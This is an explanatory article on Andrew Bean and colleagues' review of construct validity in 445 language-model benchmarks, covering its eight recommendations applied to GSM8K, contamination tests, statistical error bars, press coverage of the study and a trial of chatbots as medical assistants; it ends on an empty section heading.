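# Andrew Bean's construct-validity recommendations for language-model benchmarks and their reception

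## What the review of 445 benchmarks examined and found

A benchmark is a standard set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare artificial intelligence (AI) models. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, are tested on hundreds of them, for abilities such as reasoning and traits such as harmlessness. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 of these benchmarks and asked whether each one measures what its makers claim. They found weaknesses in almost every paper and wrote eight recommendations, with a checklist, for people who build benchmarks. The paper was released in November 2025 and appeared at NeurIPS, one of the main machine-learning conferences.

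Andrew Bean, the first of the review's 42 authors, is a doctoral student at the Oxford Internet Institute. He had previously helped build benchmarks, including LINGOLY, a set of olympiad puzzles about rare and extinct languages. In the institute's press release for the review, *Study identifies weaknesses in how AI systems are evaluated* (2025), he said, "Benchmarks underpin nearly all claims about advances in AI."

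### From a maths problem to a claim about reasoning

The review divides a benchmark into parts. The phenomenon is the ability or trait that the benchmark's makers want to measure. The task is what the model has to do, and a single question or problem is a task item. The metric is the rule for turning the model's answers into a score. In the review's example, GSM8K, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is answering grade-school word problems, and the metric is exact match, which counts a final answer as correct only if it matches the expected one.

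In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) at OpenAI introduced GSM8K, a set of about 8,500 problems that they paid people to write, with 1,000 set aside for testing. In one printed sample, Tina buys three 12-packs of soda for a party of six, including herself. Half of the people drink three sodas each, two drink four and one drinks five. The solver must work out how many sodas are left. The printed answer is 11, but the six people drink 22 of the 36 sodas, which leaves 14; whoever wrote the solution counted Tina twice. Under exact-match scoring, a model that reasoned correctly to 14 would get no credit. Cobbe and colleagues note that some solutions also reach the right number through flawed reasoning. They estimated that fewer than 2% of the problems contain serious errors, so the soda problem is unusual, but it shows how a score can misrepresent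 the ability it is meant to measure.

Construct validity is the degree to which a score is evidence about the phenomenon the test is meant to measure. The term comes from psychology, where Cronbach and Meehl (1955) developed an idea from a committee of the American Psychological Association in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*. Testers can check some tests against an outside fact, as when an employer compares scores on a block puzzle with later performance at work. For other tests, they can define the whole range of relevant questions and sample from it. Anxiety has no undisputed measure to compare scores with and no complete list of relevant questions, so testers have to argue from several kinds of indirect evidence for traits like this.

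Their worked example is a "test X" whose scores correlate at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat on hearing that they have failed a psychology exam. That correlation needs no interpretation if X is used only to predict sweaty palms. Claiming that X measures proneness to anxiety requires more evidence, because X might measure academic ambition instead. The tester then finds that X correlates at 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of tenseness, at 0.68 with an existing anxiety scale, and hardly at all with social class or career aims. These results make the ambition interpretation unlikely and give some support to the anxiety interpretation.

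Psychologists later named the two halves of that argument. A test has convergent validity if its scores agree with other tests of the same phenomenon, and discriminant validity if they agree less with tests of different ones. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Validity*, a textbook chapter on AI evaluation, uses GSM8K as an example. Models that do well on it should also do well on MATH, a set of competition problems, and the link to tests of commonsense knowledge should be weaker. A test has face validity if it looks, at first sight, like a fair test of the phenomenon, and content validity if its items cover all the important aspects. Ecological validity is how closely the test resembles the real setting it is meant to represent, and predictive validity is how well its scores forecast later performance.

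Repeating a test does not show whether it measures what it is meant to measure. The same textbook chapter describes a hypothetical coding benchmark with very stable rankings whose items come from a popular tutorial site. If the top models trained on that site, the stable scores measure memorization.

### How the authors chose and read the papers

Bean and colleagues started with 46,114 papers from the proceedings of six conferences, three on machine learning (ICML, ICLR and NeurIPS, 2018 to 2024) and three on language processing (ACL, NAACL and EMNLP, 2020 to 2024). They searched titles and abstracts for "benchmark" together with "LLM" or "language model", which left 2,189 papers, only 14 of them from 2018 and 2019.

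GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, then screened the titles and abstracts in three steps. It removed 1,251 papers that did not create a benchmark, 92 that relied on material other than text and images, such as audio, and 324 that were mainly about something other than a new benchmark. The authors divided the remaining 522 among 29 expert reviewers by field. The reviewers applied the criteria again by hand, also excluding papers that only repackaged older benchmarks, and kept 445.

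For each paper, one reviewer answered a fixed list of questions, called a codebook, about the phenomenon, the task, the metric and the claims. A second reviewer matched the answers to a short list of options so they could be counted, and the first reviewer checked the matches. The review's percentages come from these counts.

Bean read 50 of the papers, went through the annotations on all 445, and grouped the recurring problems into a first set of recommendations. He and his co-authors then refined the set over five meetings. The recommendations therefore rest on expert judgement about a large body of notes, and an error in one percentage would not invalidate them.

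### The main results

Of the benchmarks, 18.5% aimed to measure reasoning, 8.1% alignment (roughly, whether a model behaves as people intend), and 5.7% code generation. Most papers (78.2%) defined the phenomenon they aimed to measure, but the reviewers judged 47.8% of those definitions to be contested. A contested term, such as "harmlessness", is one that other researchers use for something else or that has no clear definition.

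Definitions were contested in 47.8% of the papers that offered one, or about 37% of all papers, yet the review's recommendations give the figure as 47.8% of benchmarks. Bean, Hafner and colleagues were less precise still in *When high scores don’t mean high intelligence*, a general-audience article for the news site Transformer, where they wrote that about half of the papers gave no clear definition. Presumably they counted contested definitions as unclear, since only about 22% of papers had no definition at all.

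Fewer than one benchmark in ten used complete real-world tasks, such as writing a database query from a plain-language request. Constructed tasks, such as questions about what the characters in an invented conversation believe, appeared in 40.7%. Of the benchmarks, 12.3% relied only on convenience sampling, which means taking items because they are easy to get, and another 27.0% used it in part. The total is therefore 39.3%, although the paper's recommendations give 27.0% as if it were the total.

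The figures for reused material contain a similar slip. In the results, 38.2% of benchmarks used human exams and other pre-existing sources, and a separate 42.6% reused data from earlier benchmarks. In the recommendations, 38.2% is instead the share that reused "previous benchmarks or human exams". The two descriptions cannot both be right, because the second group would include the 42.6% that reused earlier benchmarks and so could not be smaller than 42.6%.

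For scoring, 81.3% of the benchmarks used exact matching at least in part. Only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when comparing results. Without such methods, readers cannot tell whether a small lead is due to chance.

About half of the papers (53.4%) offered some evidence that their benchmark was valid. The authors report that 35.2% compared their results with similar benchmarks, 32.4% with human performance and 31.2% with a more realistic setting. The last figure overstates how many papers made such a comparison, because in the codebook counts 119 papers fall under "the benchmark is itself realistic" and only 23 under an actual comparison with results from realistic use.

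One result in the appendix points the other way. Asked whether a paper's claims were consistent with the scope of its own definition, the reviewers answered yes 435 times and no 18 times. The authors do not discuss this count in their main results. If it is right, benchmark builders seldom claim more than their definitions allow, and the problems arise earlier, in the definition itself or in turning it into task items.

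The review's broadest finding is that almost all the papers have weaknesses. Bean and his co-authors explained in the Transformer article that the vast majority had departed from best practice in at least one of five areas, so a paper that does well in four areas but not the fifth counts as weak. If 70% of papers followed each of five practices, independently of one another, only 17% would follow all five. The finding is therefore compatible with a field in which most papers do most things properly, and it is less informative than the separate percentages.

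### How far the reviewers agreed with one another

A codebook is a measuring instrument too. To test theirs, Bean and colleagues had two reviewers independently code a random sample of 46 papers. They report how often the two gave the same answer, and then correct for chance with a statistic called the Brennan–Prediger kappa:

(P − 1/k) / (1 − 1/k)

Here P is the observed rate of agreement and k is the number of possible answers. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means the agreement expected from picking answers at random. The mean across 30 questions was 0.524, which the authors call moderate. Agreement varied widely between questions, and several of the best-known findings come from questions where it was low.

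| Question to the reviewers | Result in the review | Raw agreement | Corrected for chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the paper define its phenomenon? | 78.2% yes | 53.7% | 0.073 |
| How did the makers sample the task items? | 12.3% by convenience only, another 27.0% in part | 37.8% | 0.122 |
| How close is the task to real use? | under 10% complete real-world tasks | 31.7% | 0.146 |
| Do the makers assess the benchmark's validity? | 53.4% offer evidence | 53.7% | 0.305 |
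| Is the definition contested? | 47.8% of definitions | 48.8% | 0.317 |
| Do the claims fit the definition? | 435 yes, 18 no | 92.7% | 0.854 |
| Does the paper use statistics to compare results? | 16.0% yes | not reported | not reported |

The first row is the most awkward, because the reviewers agreed on only 53.66% of papers, and tossing coins would give about 50%. For a yes-or-no question k is 2, so the formula becomes 2P − 1, and 2 × 0.5366 − 1 = 0.073. (The raw figure matches 22 papers out of 41; a reviewer had probably excluded the other five in the sample.) Coin-tossing is a lenient standard, since two reviewers who each said yes to a random 78.2% of papers would agree on about 66% of them, more than the real pairs did.

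The 78.2% figure could still be roughly right if the reviewers' errors cancelled out, but the agreement data give no reason to think they did. The experts probably had different ideas of what it takes to define a phenomenon "explicitly". Their codebook didn't specify what counts as a definition, although the first item on their checklist requires benchmark builders to provide a precise working definition.

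The sampling figure is weaker than it looks, because reviewers could tick several methods and the authors counted an overlap of more than 0.3 as agreement. If one reviewer ticked "random" and "targeted" and the other ticked "targeted" and "convenience", their overlap of one option in three counted as agreement. Even under this rule, the corrected figure was only 0.122. The authors identify sampling and realism as questions that need better definitions.

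High agreement can also mislead when nearly all the answers are the same. Reviewers said yes 96% of the time on whether claims fit definitions. At that rate, they would agree on about 92% of papers even if they gave their few noes at random, and the observed agreement was 92.7%. The 0.854 therefore confirms that the reviewers rarely saw overclaiming, but it does not show that they would have recognised it when it occurred, so the 435-to-18 count is best treated as tentative evidence.

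The 16.0% figure has no agreement score, because the review's agreement table omits the question about statistics. It is probably sounder than most of the review's figures, since agreement was generally high on factual questions, and whether a paper contains error bars or a significance test is more factual than whether its task is realistic. The figure does depend on what one counts. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (Anand, 2026) audited 628 papers that use a language model to judge other models' answers, and found that between 46% and 67% reported some uncertainty. This does not conflict with the 16.0%, because those papers come from a different body of work, and reporting any uncertainty is an easier condition to meet than using it to compare results. Anand had two AI models code every paper and checked them against blind human coding, with a chance-corrected agreement of 0.73.

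### What the sample leaves out

The automated screening could have dropped relevant papers before any person saw them, so Bean and colleagues checked it by sorting 50 of the 2,189 papers by hand. Nine belonged in the review, and GPT-4o mini had kept eight, which gives the 89% recall they report. With only nine relevant papers, the 95% interval for recall runs from roughly 57% to 98%, so the review could have missed anywhere from about ten benchmarks to more than 300. The authors call the screening highly effective, though not perfect, and acknowledge that it may have introduced systematic errors they did not detect.

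They concede other limits. With so many papers, they could assign only a few reviewers to each, which made the coding less robust. The keyword search may have missed older papers that used different terms. The review covered only six conferences, so it left out benchmarks published in specialist venues, such as those of a single professional field.

The largest gap is in benchmarks from industry laboratories. The authors reviewed only conference proceedings, which left out benchmarks that companies release without formal peer review, and they acknowledge that some of these may be influential. OpenAI released GSM8K this way, as an online preprint. The percentages therefore describe benchmarks published at academic conferences up to 2024, which only partly overlap with the tests that AI companies cite when they announce a new model.

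## The eight recommendations and how to apply them

Bean and colleagues wrote three or four checklist items for each of their eight recommendations, then applied the checklist to GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. They chose GSM8K because many researchers use it and it shows simple ways to follow many, but not all, of the recommendations.

### Define the phenomenon and measure only that

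The first recommendation is that builders define exactly what phenomenon they mean to measure, say which aspects they leave out, and measure any sub-components separately. Without a definition, readers cannot tell what a score measures. Where researchers disagree about a term, Bean and colleagues suggest also saying what it excludes, such as repeating a memorised answer in the case of reasoning. A definition takes little effort to write. It won't end an argument over a word like "harmlessness", but, as Bean and colleagues put it in their Transformer article, it at least lets later users check whether the benchmark covers their own case.

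GSM8K does fairly well here, since its makers named both the phenomenon and the task. Bean and colleagues object that its difficulty comes from a mixture of "reading comprehension" and "logical reasoning", and they propose that annotators mark how much of each skill every problem requires. They attribute those two phrases to GSM8K's makers, which is slightly inaccurate. Cobbe and colleagues used them to describe another benchmark, LogiQA, and wrote that GSM8K is similar because a solver has to interpret the question properly and reason through the steps. GSM8K does still mix the two skills. In the soda problem, a model that misreads "half of the people" gets the same score as one that reads it correctly but reasons badly.

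The second recommendation is about confounders, which are abilities or conditions outside the phenomenon being measured that still change the score. In the Oxford Internet Institute's example, a model solves a logic puzzle but fails to present the answer in a complicated required format, so it looks worse than it is. Builders should control for such side tasks, test how much the answer format affects the score, and check any software that extracts answers from a model's text.

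In GSM8K the obvious confounder is arithmetic. Cobbe and colleagues found that their models often miscalculated, so they trained the models to mark each calculation and let a calculator fill in the result. But the calculator was part of their own set-up, so other teams could leave it out and get different scores even if their models reasoned equally well. Bean and colleagues propose instead that the model answer with an expression, which the scoring software evaluates. A model that answered the soda problem with 36 − (9 + 8 + 5) would then get credit even if it could not do the arithmetic.

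Format also has a large effect. When Cobbe and colleagues trained one of their smaller models to give only the final answer, its score fell from 20.6% to 5.2%. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, found two further problems with the standard testing software. It cut responses off at 256 tokens (word fragments), before some models had finished their working, so they raised the limit to 1,000. It also took the last number in a response as the answer, so some correct answers counted as wrong. They had people extract the answers by hand for a subset of models, the kind of check the second recommendation calls for, and found no major change in the results.

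Builders can separately measure a skill the benchmark isn't meant to test and adjust for it, or allow retries so that a formatting slip does not count as a failure of reasoning. Both require more testing, and some skills cannot be separated, since a word problem always requires reading. Confounding can also go unnoticed for years. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) cites a factor analysis, a method for finding a few underlying abilities behind many scores, in which BBQ, a benchmark for social bias, was more closely tied to reasoning than to bias.

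### Choose representative items and account for reused ones

A benchmark includes only a small sample of the possible items for a task, and the third recommendation is meant to prevent conclusions about the whole set from being based on an unusual part of it. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, a mathematics exam that students take without calculators. The examiners choose numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a model's AIME score would not predict its performance with larger numbers, which are hard for language models. The checklist steps are to sample items that represent the whole task, verify them, and include some that test known weaknesses of language models, such as sensitivity to rewording.

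There is no register of all grade-school maths problems to sample from at random, so builders have to map out the range of problems themselves and decide how much of it to cover. In the Transformer article, Bean and his co-authors call this a trade-off between completeness and cost, which forces builders to assume some kinds of generalisation without testing them. They advise concentrating on variations that people are robust to but models often are not, such as adding digits to a number or changing an unimportant detail.

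GSM8K's makers gave their writers varied starting prompts and had other workers check the problems, as Bean and colleagues recommend, but they included no reworded versions. Item quality also matters more as scores rise. The makers' estimate allows for just under 2% of the 1,000 test problems to be faulty, or nearly 20 problems. Zhang and colleagues put the top models above 95% by June 2024, which leaves fewer than 50 wrong answers, and faulty problems could account for a good share of them. For this reason, Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, cleaned up items from fifteen popular benchmarks. Once the faulty labels were gone, they found that the leading models of the time still failed some elementary word problems, and that the label errors had hidden these failures.

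Their work also reuses an existing dataset, which the fourth recommendation covers. Builders who reuse a dataset inherit its flaws and its choice of task, and models are more likely to have seen it in training. Bean and colleagues prefer new datasets. Builders who do reuse one should say so, report its strengths and limitations, explain their changes, and compare scores on the new and old versions. This takes little work compared with writing new problems, and reuse also has benefits, since repeated work on a dataset can improve it. The recommendation does not apply to GSM8K itself, which OpenAI had written from scratch.

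### Prepare for contamination

If test items, or material close to them, appear in a model's training data, the model may recall an answer instead of working it out. Builders should test for this contamination, keep back some items for later use, and check whether common training data already contains the items' sources. For GSM8K, Bean and colleagues recommend held-out items and a canary string, a unique piece of text that builders add to a benchmark's files so that AI developers can find them and remove them from training data. Reuel, Hardy and colleagues point out in *BetterBench* (2024), an earlier guide to benchmark quality, that builders cannot force developers to use the string this way.

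Zhang and colleagues, at the data company Scale AI, measured how much GSM8K scores depended on the benchmark's particular problems. They showed annotators three GSM8K problems at a time and had them write new ones of the same difficulty, without help from a language model. Of 2,108 drafts, 1,205 passed the checks and became a parallel test called GSM1k.

The comparison works only if the two sets are equally hard, so Zhang and colleagues tested that in several ways. People trying to pick the one new problem out of five were right 21.8% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. Annotators solved an average of 4.36 new problems in 15 minutes and 4.07 old ones, so the new set was perhaps slightly easier. Two models trained only on data from before GSM8K's release did about equally well on both sets.

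They then ran the models available in spring and summer 2024. The worst lost about 8% in accuracy on the new problems. The Phi and Mistral families did worse on GSM1k at almost every size, and the Yi, Gemma and CodeLlama models did too, though less consistently. The leading GPT, Claude and Gemini models showed little or no drop, and Mistral Large was the only Mistral model of which this was also true. Even the models that dropped had learned something general, since Phi-2 lost 6% but still solved more than half of the new problems.

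Memorisation seems to explain part of the gap. Models that assigned a higher probability to the text of GSM8K's test problems tended to have larger gaps, but the rank correlation was only 0.36. The Llemma models showed almost no gap even though their training data included a few GSM8K problems. Math-Shepherd, a model trained specially for mathematics, had one of the largest gaps but showed little sign of having memorised the text. Zhang and colleagues suggest that developers may also train on similar problems, or pick whichever version of a model scores best on the benchmark.

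Bean and colleagues cite this study for "significant performance drops" and conclude that contamination has probably contributed to rising GSM8K scores. That reading is fair for the Phi and Mistral families but fits the strongest models of 2024 badly, since they did about as well on problems they could not have seen as on GSM8K.

Held-out items have drawbacks too. Someone has to guard them and run the tests, and to test proprietary models, Zhang and colleagues had to send their secret problems to the companies that own the models. They also committed to publishing the set by June 2025 at the latest. *Benchmark Contamination* (2026) distinguishes at least five kinds of contamination and concludes that a private test set addresses only one of them, though two outside coders who applied its categories agreed poorly (a median of 0.21 on a scale where 1 is perfect). Builders can also use a program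 to generate new items, but Zhang and colleagues note that this mostly produces the same problems with different numbers. In the Transformer article, Bean and his co-authors call contamination "basically inevitable at this point".

### Use statistical methods to compare models

The sixth recommendation is meant to keep luck from being mistaken for ability. Builders should report how many items they used, whether that number is large enough to detect the differences they care about, and an uncertainty estimate for every main score. Where people rate the answers, builders should describe the raters and preserve real disagreement among them rather than average it into a single label.

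Evan Miller, who works at the AI company Anthropic, set out the standard formulas for this in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024). He treats a benchmark's questions as a random draw from a much larger pool. A different draw would have produced a somewhat different score, and the standard error measures how different it would typically be.

Suppose that two models answer the same 500 questions, and model A scores 76% and model B 74%. For a proportion p on n questions, the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n):

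A: √(0.76 × 0.24 / 500) = 0.0191

B: √(0.74 × 0.26 / 500) = 0.0196

If the two scores came from independent samples, the standard error of the gap would be √(0.0191² + 0.0196²) = 0.0274. Multiplying by 1.96 gives a 95% confidence margin of 0.054, or 5.4 points. The gap is therefore 2 points, plus or minus 5.4, so B could easily be the better model.

That calculation throws information away, because both models answered the same questions, and a question that is hard for one tends to be hard for the other. Miller's paired method looks at the difference on each question. Say that both models are right on 350 questions and both wrong on 100, while A alone is right on 30 and B alone on 20. The difference is then +1 on 30 questions, −1 on 20, and 0 on the other 450. Its mean is 10/500 = 0.02, the same 2 points as before. Its variance is the average squared difference minus the square of the mean:

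50/500 − 0.02² = 0.0996

The standard error is √(0.0996/500) = 0.0141, so the margin is 1.96 × 0.0141 = 0.028, or 2.8 points. Pairing has cut the margin almost in half without adding any questions, but the interval around the 2-point gap still runs from −0.8 to 4.8 points, so the data remain compatible with no difference.

More questions would help. To calculate the number needed, Miller multiplies the variance by (1.96 + 0.84)² and divides by the square of the gap. The two constants correspond to a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. With the variance above, a true gap of 2 points requires about 1,950 questions. Miller's own example, with a gap of 3 points and a slightly larger variance, requires 969, and he advises builders of new benchmarks to include at least 1,000.

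The simple formulas understate the error when questions come in groups. DROP, a reading test, has many questions about each passage, and a model that misunderstands a passage will get several of them wrong. When Miller allowed for this, the standard error on DROP tripled. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, add that the usual method gives error bars that are too small on benchmarks with fewer than a few hundred questions, and offer alternatives.

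None of this requires running the models again, but the paired method needs each model's result on each question, which a table of total scores does not contain. An interval cannot correct for badly chosen questions, because it covers only the chance variation from drawing them from a pool of similar ones.

Bean and colleagues approve of GSM8K on this point because its makers used a large sample and reported standard deviations over several runs. That approval is generous, since the three runs used the same test problems. The standard deviations therefore measure how much results vary between runs, but not the uncertainty from the choice of problems.

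### Analyse the errors and justify the benchmark

A score does not show why a model failed, so under the seventh recommendation, builders look through the wrong answers, count the common types, and check whether the failures reflect the phenomenon being measured or a confounder. If most wrong answers on a reasoning test are formatting errors, the builders should change the test or its scoring. Bean and colleagues cite a study of dangerous capabilities in which researchers ran the same tasks repeatedly and found that the best results came from answers the model seldom gave. The model could solve the tasks but was unlikely to do so on any one attempt.

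Bean and colleagues write that GSM8K's makers conducted no error analysis. Cobbe and colleagues noticed that calculation mistakes were common and added a calculator for that reason, but they did not publish a breakdown of the errors. Other researchers later sorted GSM8K errors into types and used the results to improve models. Error analysis takes time because somebody has to read the answers, and new models may fail in new ways. Analyzing only wrong answers also misses cases where a model reaches the right number through faulty reasoning, so builders who care about reasoning need to read some correct answers as well.

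The last recommendation is to argue openly that the benchmark measures what its makers say it does. They should explain each step from the definition to the task, the items and the scoring, connect the phenomenon to real applications, compare the benchmark with existing ones, and admit the compromises. Multiple-choice questions, for instance, are easy to score, but models can exploit the format, and few people use a chatbot that way. Without such an argument, people can misread a good score. In the Oxford press release's example, a model does well on multiple-choice questions from medical exams, and people conclude that it has a doctor's expertise.

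GSM8K's makers explained how their problems improve on earlier collections in quality and scale, but Bean and colleagues would have liked them to discuss how such problems relate to logical reasoning in general. Overall, Bean and colleagues judge GSM8K "generally valid" for measuring performance on grade-school maths. They do not extend that judgement to logical reasoning more broadly, where they ask for "greater clarity", but they do not call the benchmark invalid either. That makes sense if validity depends on how a score is used. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation failures, likewise argues that construct validity is not a single yes-or-no property, and that a benchmark unsuitable as a label for a broad ability can still be useful for detecting the effect of a particular change.

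### How to use the checklist

The checklist has 27 items in the main text of the review and 28 in the appendix, which adds an item under error analysis about running experiments, or proposing new directions, to improve models' scores. Bean and colleagues recommend going through the checklist early, while the builders can still change the task and the sampling, and again when they interpret the results. They do not expect any benchmark to satisfy every item, but they ask builders to publish the completed checklist as an appendix to their paper and give a reason for each item they skipped, so that readers can judge whether the gap matters for their own purposes.

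The review's example of an acceptable reason is that confidence intervals may take too much compute. That can be true when they require repeated runs of a compute-heavy task, but the intervals in the worked example need only the answers the builders already have.

People can also use the list to assess benchmarks they did not build. The Oxford press release names regulators among the list's intended users, and Bean and colleagues offer an interactive version online. *CRAwLeR* (2026), a paper that introduces a benchmark for finding legal texts, draws on the review to criticise earlier benchmarks in its field, partly for doubtful sampling and for using a key term without defining it.

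Little of the advice is new, as Bean and his co-authors acknowledge in the Transformer article. They quote an academic who reviewed their study and described the recommendations as, in some sense, "well-known practices for writing a valid scientific paper". The recommendations are useful mainly because they turn these practices into concrete steps for language models, such as checking the answer-extraction software or searching training data for the source material.

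For BetterBench, Reuel and colleagues drew up 46 criteria from the literature and from interviews with more than 20 people, including policymakers, developers and users, and scored 24 benchmarks against them. Several criteria match items on the later checklist: defining the concept, explaining how it translates into a task, dealing with sensitivity to input, and reporting uncertainty. Many others, such as providing working code, a licence and a contact person, concern whether people can run and maintain a benchmark.

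Reuel and colleagues left out whether a benchmark captures its concept, because they thought that would take in-depth analysis by experts in each field. Bean and colleagues' checklist goes further into that question by adding items on confounders, sampling, inherited data and what the errors reveal, but it leaves out most of the items on software and upkeep. Reuel and colleagues also award up to 15 points per criterion, so they can rank benchmarks. The newer checklist has no points, so a reader has to weigh the builders' reasons one by one.

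## What the press reported and what follows for claims about AI

The Oxford Internet Institute announced the review on 4 November 2025, about a month before the NeurIPS conference. Its press release opened with the finding that many tests of the capabilities and safety of language models lack scientific rigour. The institute also noted that the European Union's AI Act calls for risk assessments based on "appropriate technical tools and benchmarks", so a poor benchmark could mislead regulators as well as customers.

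### The coverage of November 2025

Robert Booth covered the review for the Guardian and Jared Perlo for NBC News. Bean told NBC that people should be sceptical when they hear that a model has "Ph.D. level intelligence". The technology site Dataconomy repeated the remark on 12 November. Adam Mahdi, one of the review's senior authors, told NBC that benchmarks can be "alarmingly misleading". In the Guardian, Bean called it "shocking" that only 16% of the benchmarks came with statistical tests or uncertainty estimates. In the Transformer article, Bean and colleagues described "reasoning" and "harmlessness" as "abstract and often vague".

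Other outlets were blunter. Gizmodo ran *AI Capabilities May Be Overhyped on Bogus Benchmarks, Study Finds*, with the line "They're dumber than you think and they might be cheating" below the headline. Tom Quinn's *Security Experts Uncover Major Flaws in Hundreds of AI Benchmarks*, for the Scottish site Digit, referred to "over 440 AI safety benchmarks." Computing published *Experts uncover flaws in hundreds of AI safety and performance tests*, and Tom's Guide published *AI safety tests are heavily flawed, new study finds*.

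Some details changed in the press coverage. Computing and Quinn both named the UK's AI Security Institute first, although Oxford led the work and the institute is one of 14 affiliations on the paper. Computing also presented the paper's phrase "pressing need for shared standards and best practices" as something Bean had said. Both mentioned Google's withdrawal of its Gemma model, which had invented allegations against a US senator. The episode shows that a model can do harm, but it isn't evidence about the quality of benchmarks, since neither report named one that Gemma had passed.

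### Where the reports and the paper differ

NBC reported that about half of the benchmarks fail to define what they measure. This possible mistake started in Oxford, where the press release said "around half" lacked clear definitions and Bean wrote "about half" in his own article. Neither of the paper's own counts is half, since about 22% of the papers had no definition and about 59% had either none or a contested one. The distinction between a missing definition and a contested one matters because a reader can still learn from a contested definition what the builders tested.

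The headlines about safety tests match the paper less closely. Alignment was the subject of 8.1% of the benchmarks, or about 36 of the 445. A few more safety tests may be classified under other subjects, but reasoning alone accounted for more than twice as many benchmarks as alignment. The authors also encouraged these headlines somewhat by using "safety" and "robustness" as their examples in the abstract. They selected benchmarks by conference and keyword, without regard to how many people use them, so Computing's description of them as "the most widely used tests" may be wrong.

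NBC also reported that the tests "routinely oversell" AI, and Gizmodo concluded that it was time to start taking the models' degrees back. Bean and colleagues did not measure whether benchmarks overstate AI's abilities. Their reviewers recorded how each benchmark was built and reported, and they would have needed a second, better measure of the same models to find the direction of the error. Some flaws can inflate scores, such as contamination and a practice that Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, two Stanford researchers, described to Fortune (2026), in which companies re-run evaluations under different conditions to get the highest result. Other flaws lower scores. In the review, 21.1% of the benchmarks required structured output, such as the data format JSON, and a model that is bad at producing it can, as Bean and colleagues put it, "appear incapable of a wide range of other tasks". They also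 say that complicated instructions lower weaker models' scores most, so such instructions can make the gap between two models look bigger than it is.

Gizmodo supported its reading by citing GSM8K, the grade-school maths benchmark, and the "significant performance drops" on new problems. Those drops come from the earlier experiment at Scale AI, but the leading models of 2024 showed little or no drop in it. The article also omitted the review's verdict that GSM8K is "generally valid" for grade-school maths. Mahdi's comparison, which Gizmodo took from NBC, is closer to the paper. He said that a first grader who adds two and five correctly has given the right answer, but that this is poor evidence that a fifth grader has mastered mathematical reasoning. He objects to drawing such a broad conclusion from a score, and his objection applies even if every score is accurate.

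The Guardian explained the 16% figure as the share of benchmarks with statistics showing how likely a benchmark is to be accurate, but the figure is about comparisons between models' scores. Such statistics can show that model A's lead over model B is probably not luck, but a benchmark with very narrow error bars can still measure the wrong thing. Quinn got this right, as did Briefly's *AI benchmarks hampered by bad science*, a digest of news coverage. Computing wrote that most results had been left without "any quantifiable indication of reliability", which goes a little too far, since anyone who knows the score and the number of questions can work out a rough margin of error. Bean and his co-authors are partly responsible for that version, because they tie the 16% to comparing scores in their results but write in their recommendations that only 16% "conducted any statistical testing".

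The digest also quotes OpenAI's announcement that GPT-5 "sets a new state of the art across math", with a score of 94.6% on the AIME exam as evidence. The 16% figure applies to claims like this because "state of the art" is a comparison, and without an error margin a reader cannot tell whether the lead is real. Math is also much broader than one exam, whose examiners chose numbers suited to people working without calculators.

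Overall, the press was harsher than the paper, but not much harsher than the researchers' own public statements. On their Oxford group's web page, Bean and colleagues write that "most benchmarks don't measure what matters". The review doesn't establish that, because its reviewers checked benchmarks for good practices, and a benchmark can lack several of them and still measure what it should.

### What a weak test implies about a claim

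A claim that rests on a poor test loses that support, but it may still be true. Suppose a reader gives a model a 50% chance of reasoning well, and the model then passes a reasoning benchmark. If the test is good, perhaps 90% of capable models and 20% of incapable ones pass, so the pass raises the probability to 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.2), or 82%. If the questions have leaked and 80% of incapable models pass too, the probability rises only to 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.8), or 53%. A reader who learns of the leak after the pass should therefore go from 82% back to 53%. Going down to 10%, as "dumber than you think" suggests, would take separate evidence that the model reasons badly.

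Bean had already run an experiment close to the medical-exam example in the Oxford press release. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026), Bean, Payne and colleagues gave 1,298 UK adults everyday medical scenarios. Participants said what might be wrong and chose what to do on a five-point scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. Three doctors wrote the ten scenarios and agreed on the right course of action. Four other doctors, who did not know the intended answers, listed the conditions a sensible person might consider. The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of three models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or to a control group, which could use whatever they normally would at home, usually a search engine or a health website.

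| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right course of action |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone, average | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using a model | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |

The people with a model did no better than the control group at choosing what to do, and they did worse at naming a condition, with the odds of success 1.76 times higher in the control group. Part of the gap between the two rows may be due to the scoring. An answer counted as correct if any one of the conditions listed was relevant, and people listed only 1.33 on average, so a model that lists more has more chances to be correct. The scoring would not explain why people with a model did worse than people with a search engine.

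The transcripts give a better explanation. In 16 of 30 sampled conversations, the user's first message left out necessary information. The models mentioned a relevant condition in only about two-thirds to three-quarters of all conversations, and when they did, people often left it out of their answer. The models also gave inconsistent advice to two users who described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words. One was told to seek emergency care, and the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

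None of this was visible in the benchmark scores. Bean and colleagues tested the same models on 236 medical exam questions about the same conditions, and for some scenarios the model scored above 80% on the exam while the people using it scored below 20%. They also tried having a language model play the patient, which is an easier way to make a test more realistic. The simulated patients did better than the real people, naming a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, and the two groups' results across scenarios were at best weakly related. So the exam scores were probably a sound measure of medical knowledge, but the inference from that knowledge to useful advice failed.

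The trial used models from 2024 and participants who were imagining an illness, so it cannot settle how much a chatbot of late 2026 helps a patient. It does show that an exam score is the wrong evidence for answering that question. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to score higher on medical benchmarks but consider it unclear whether real users will benefit.

### Proofs as direct evidence

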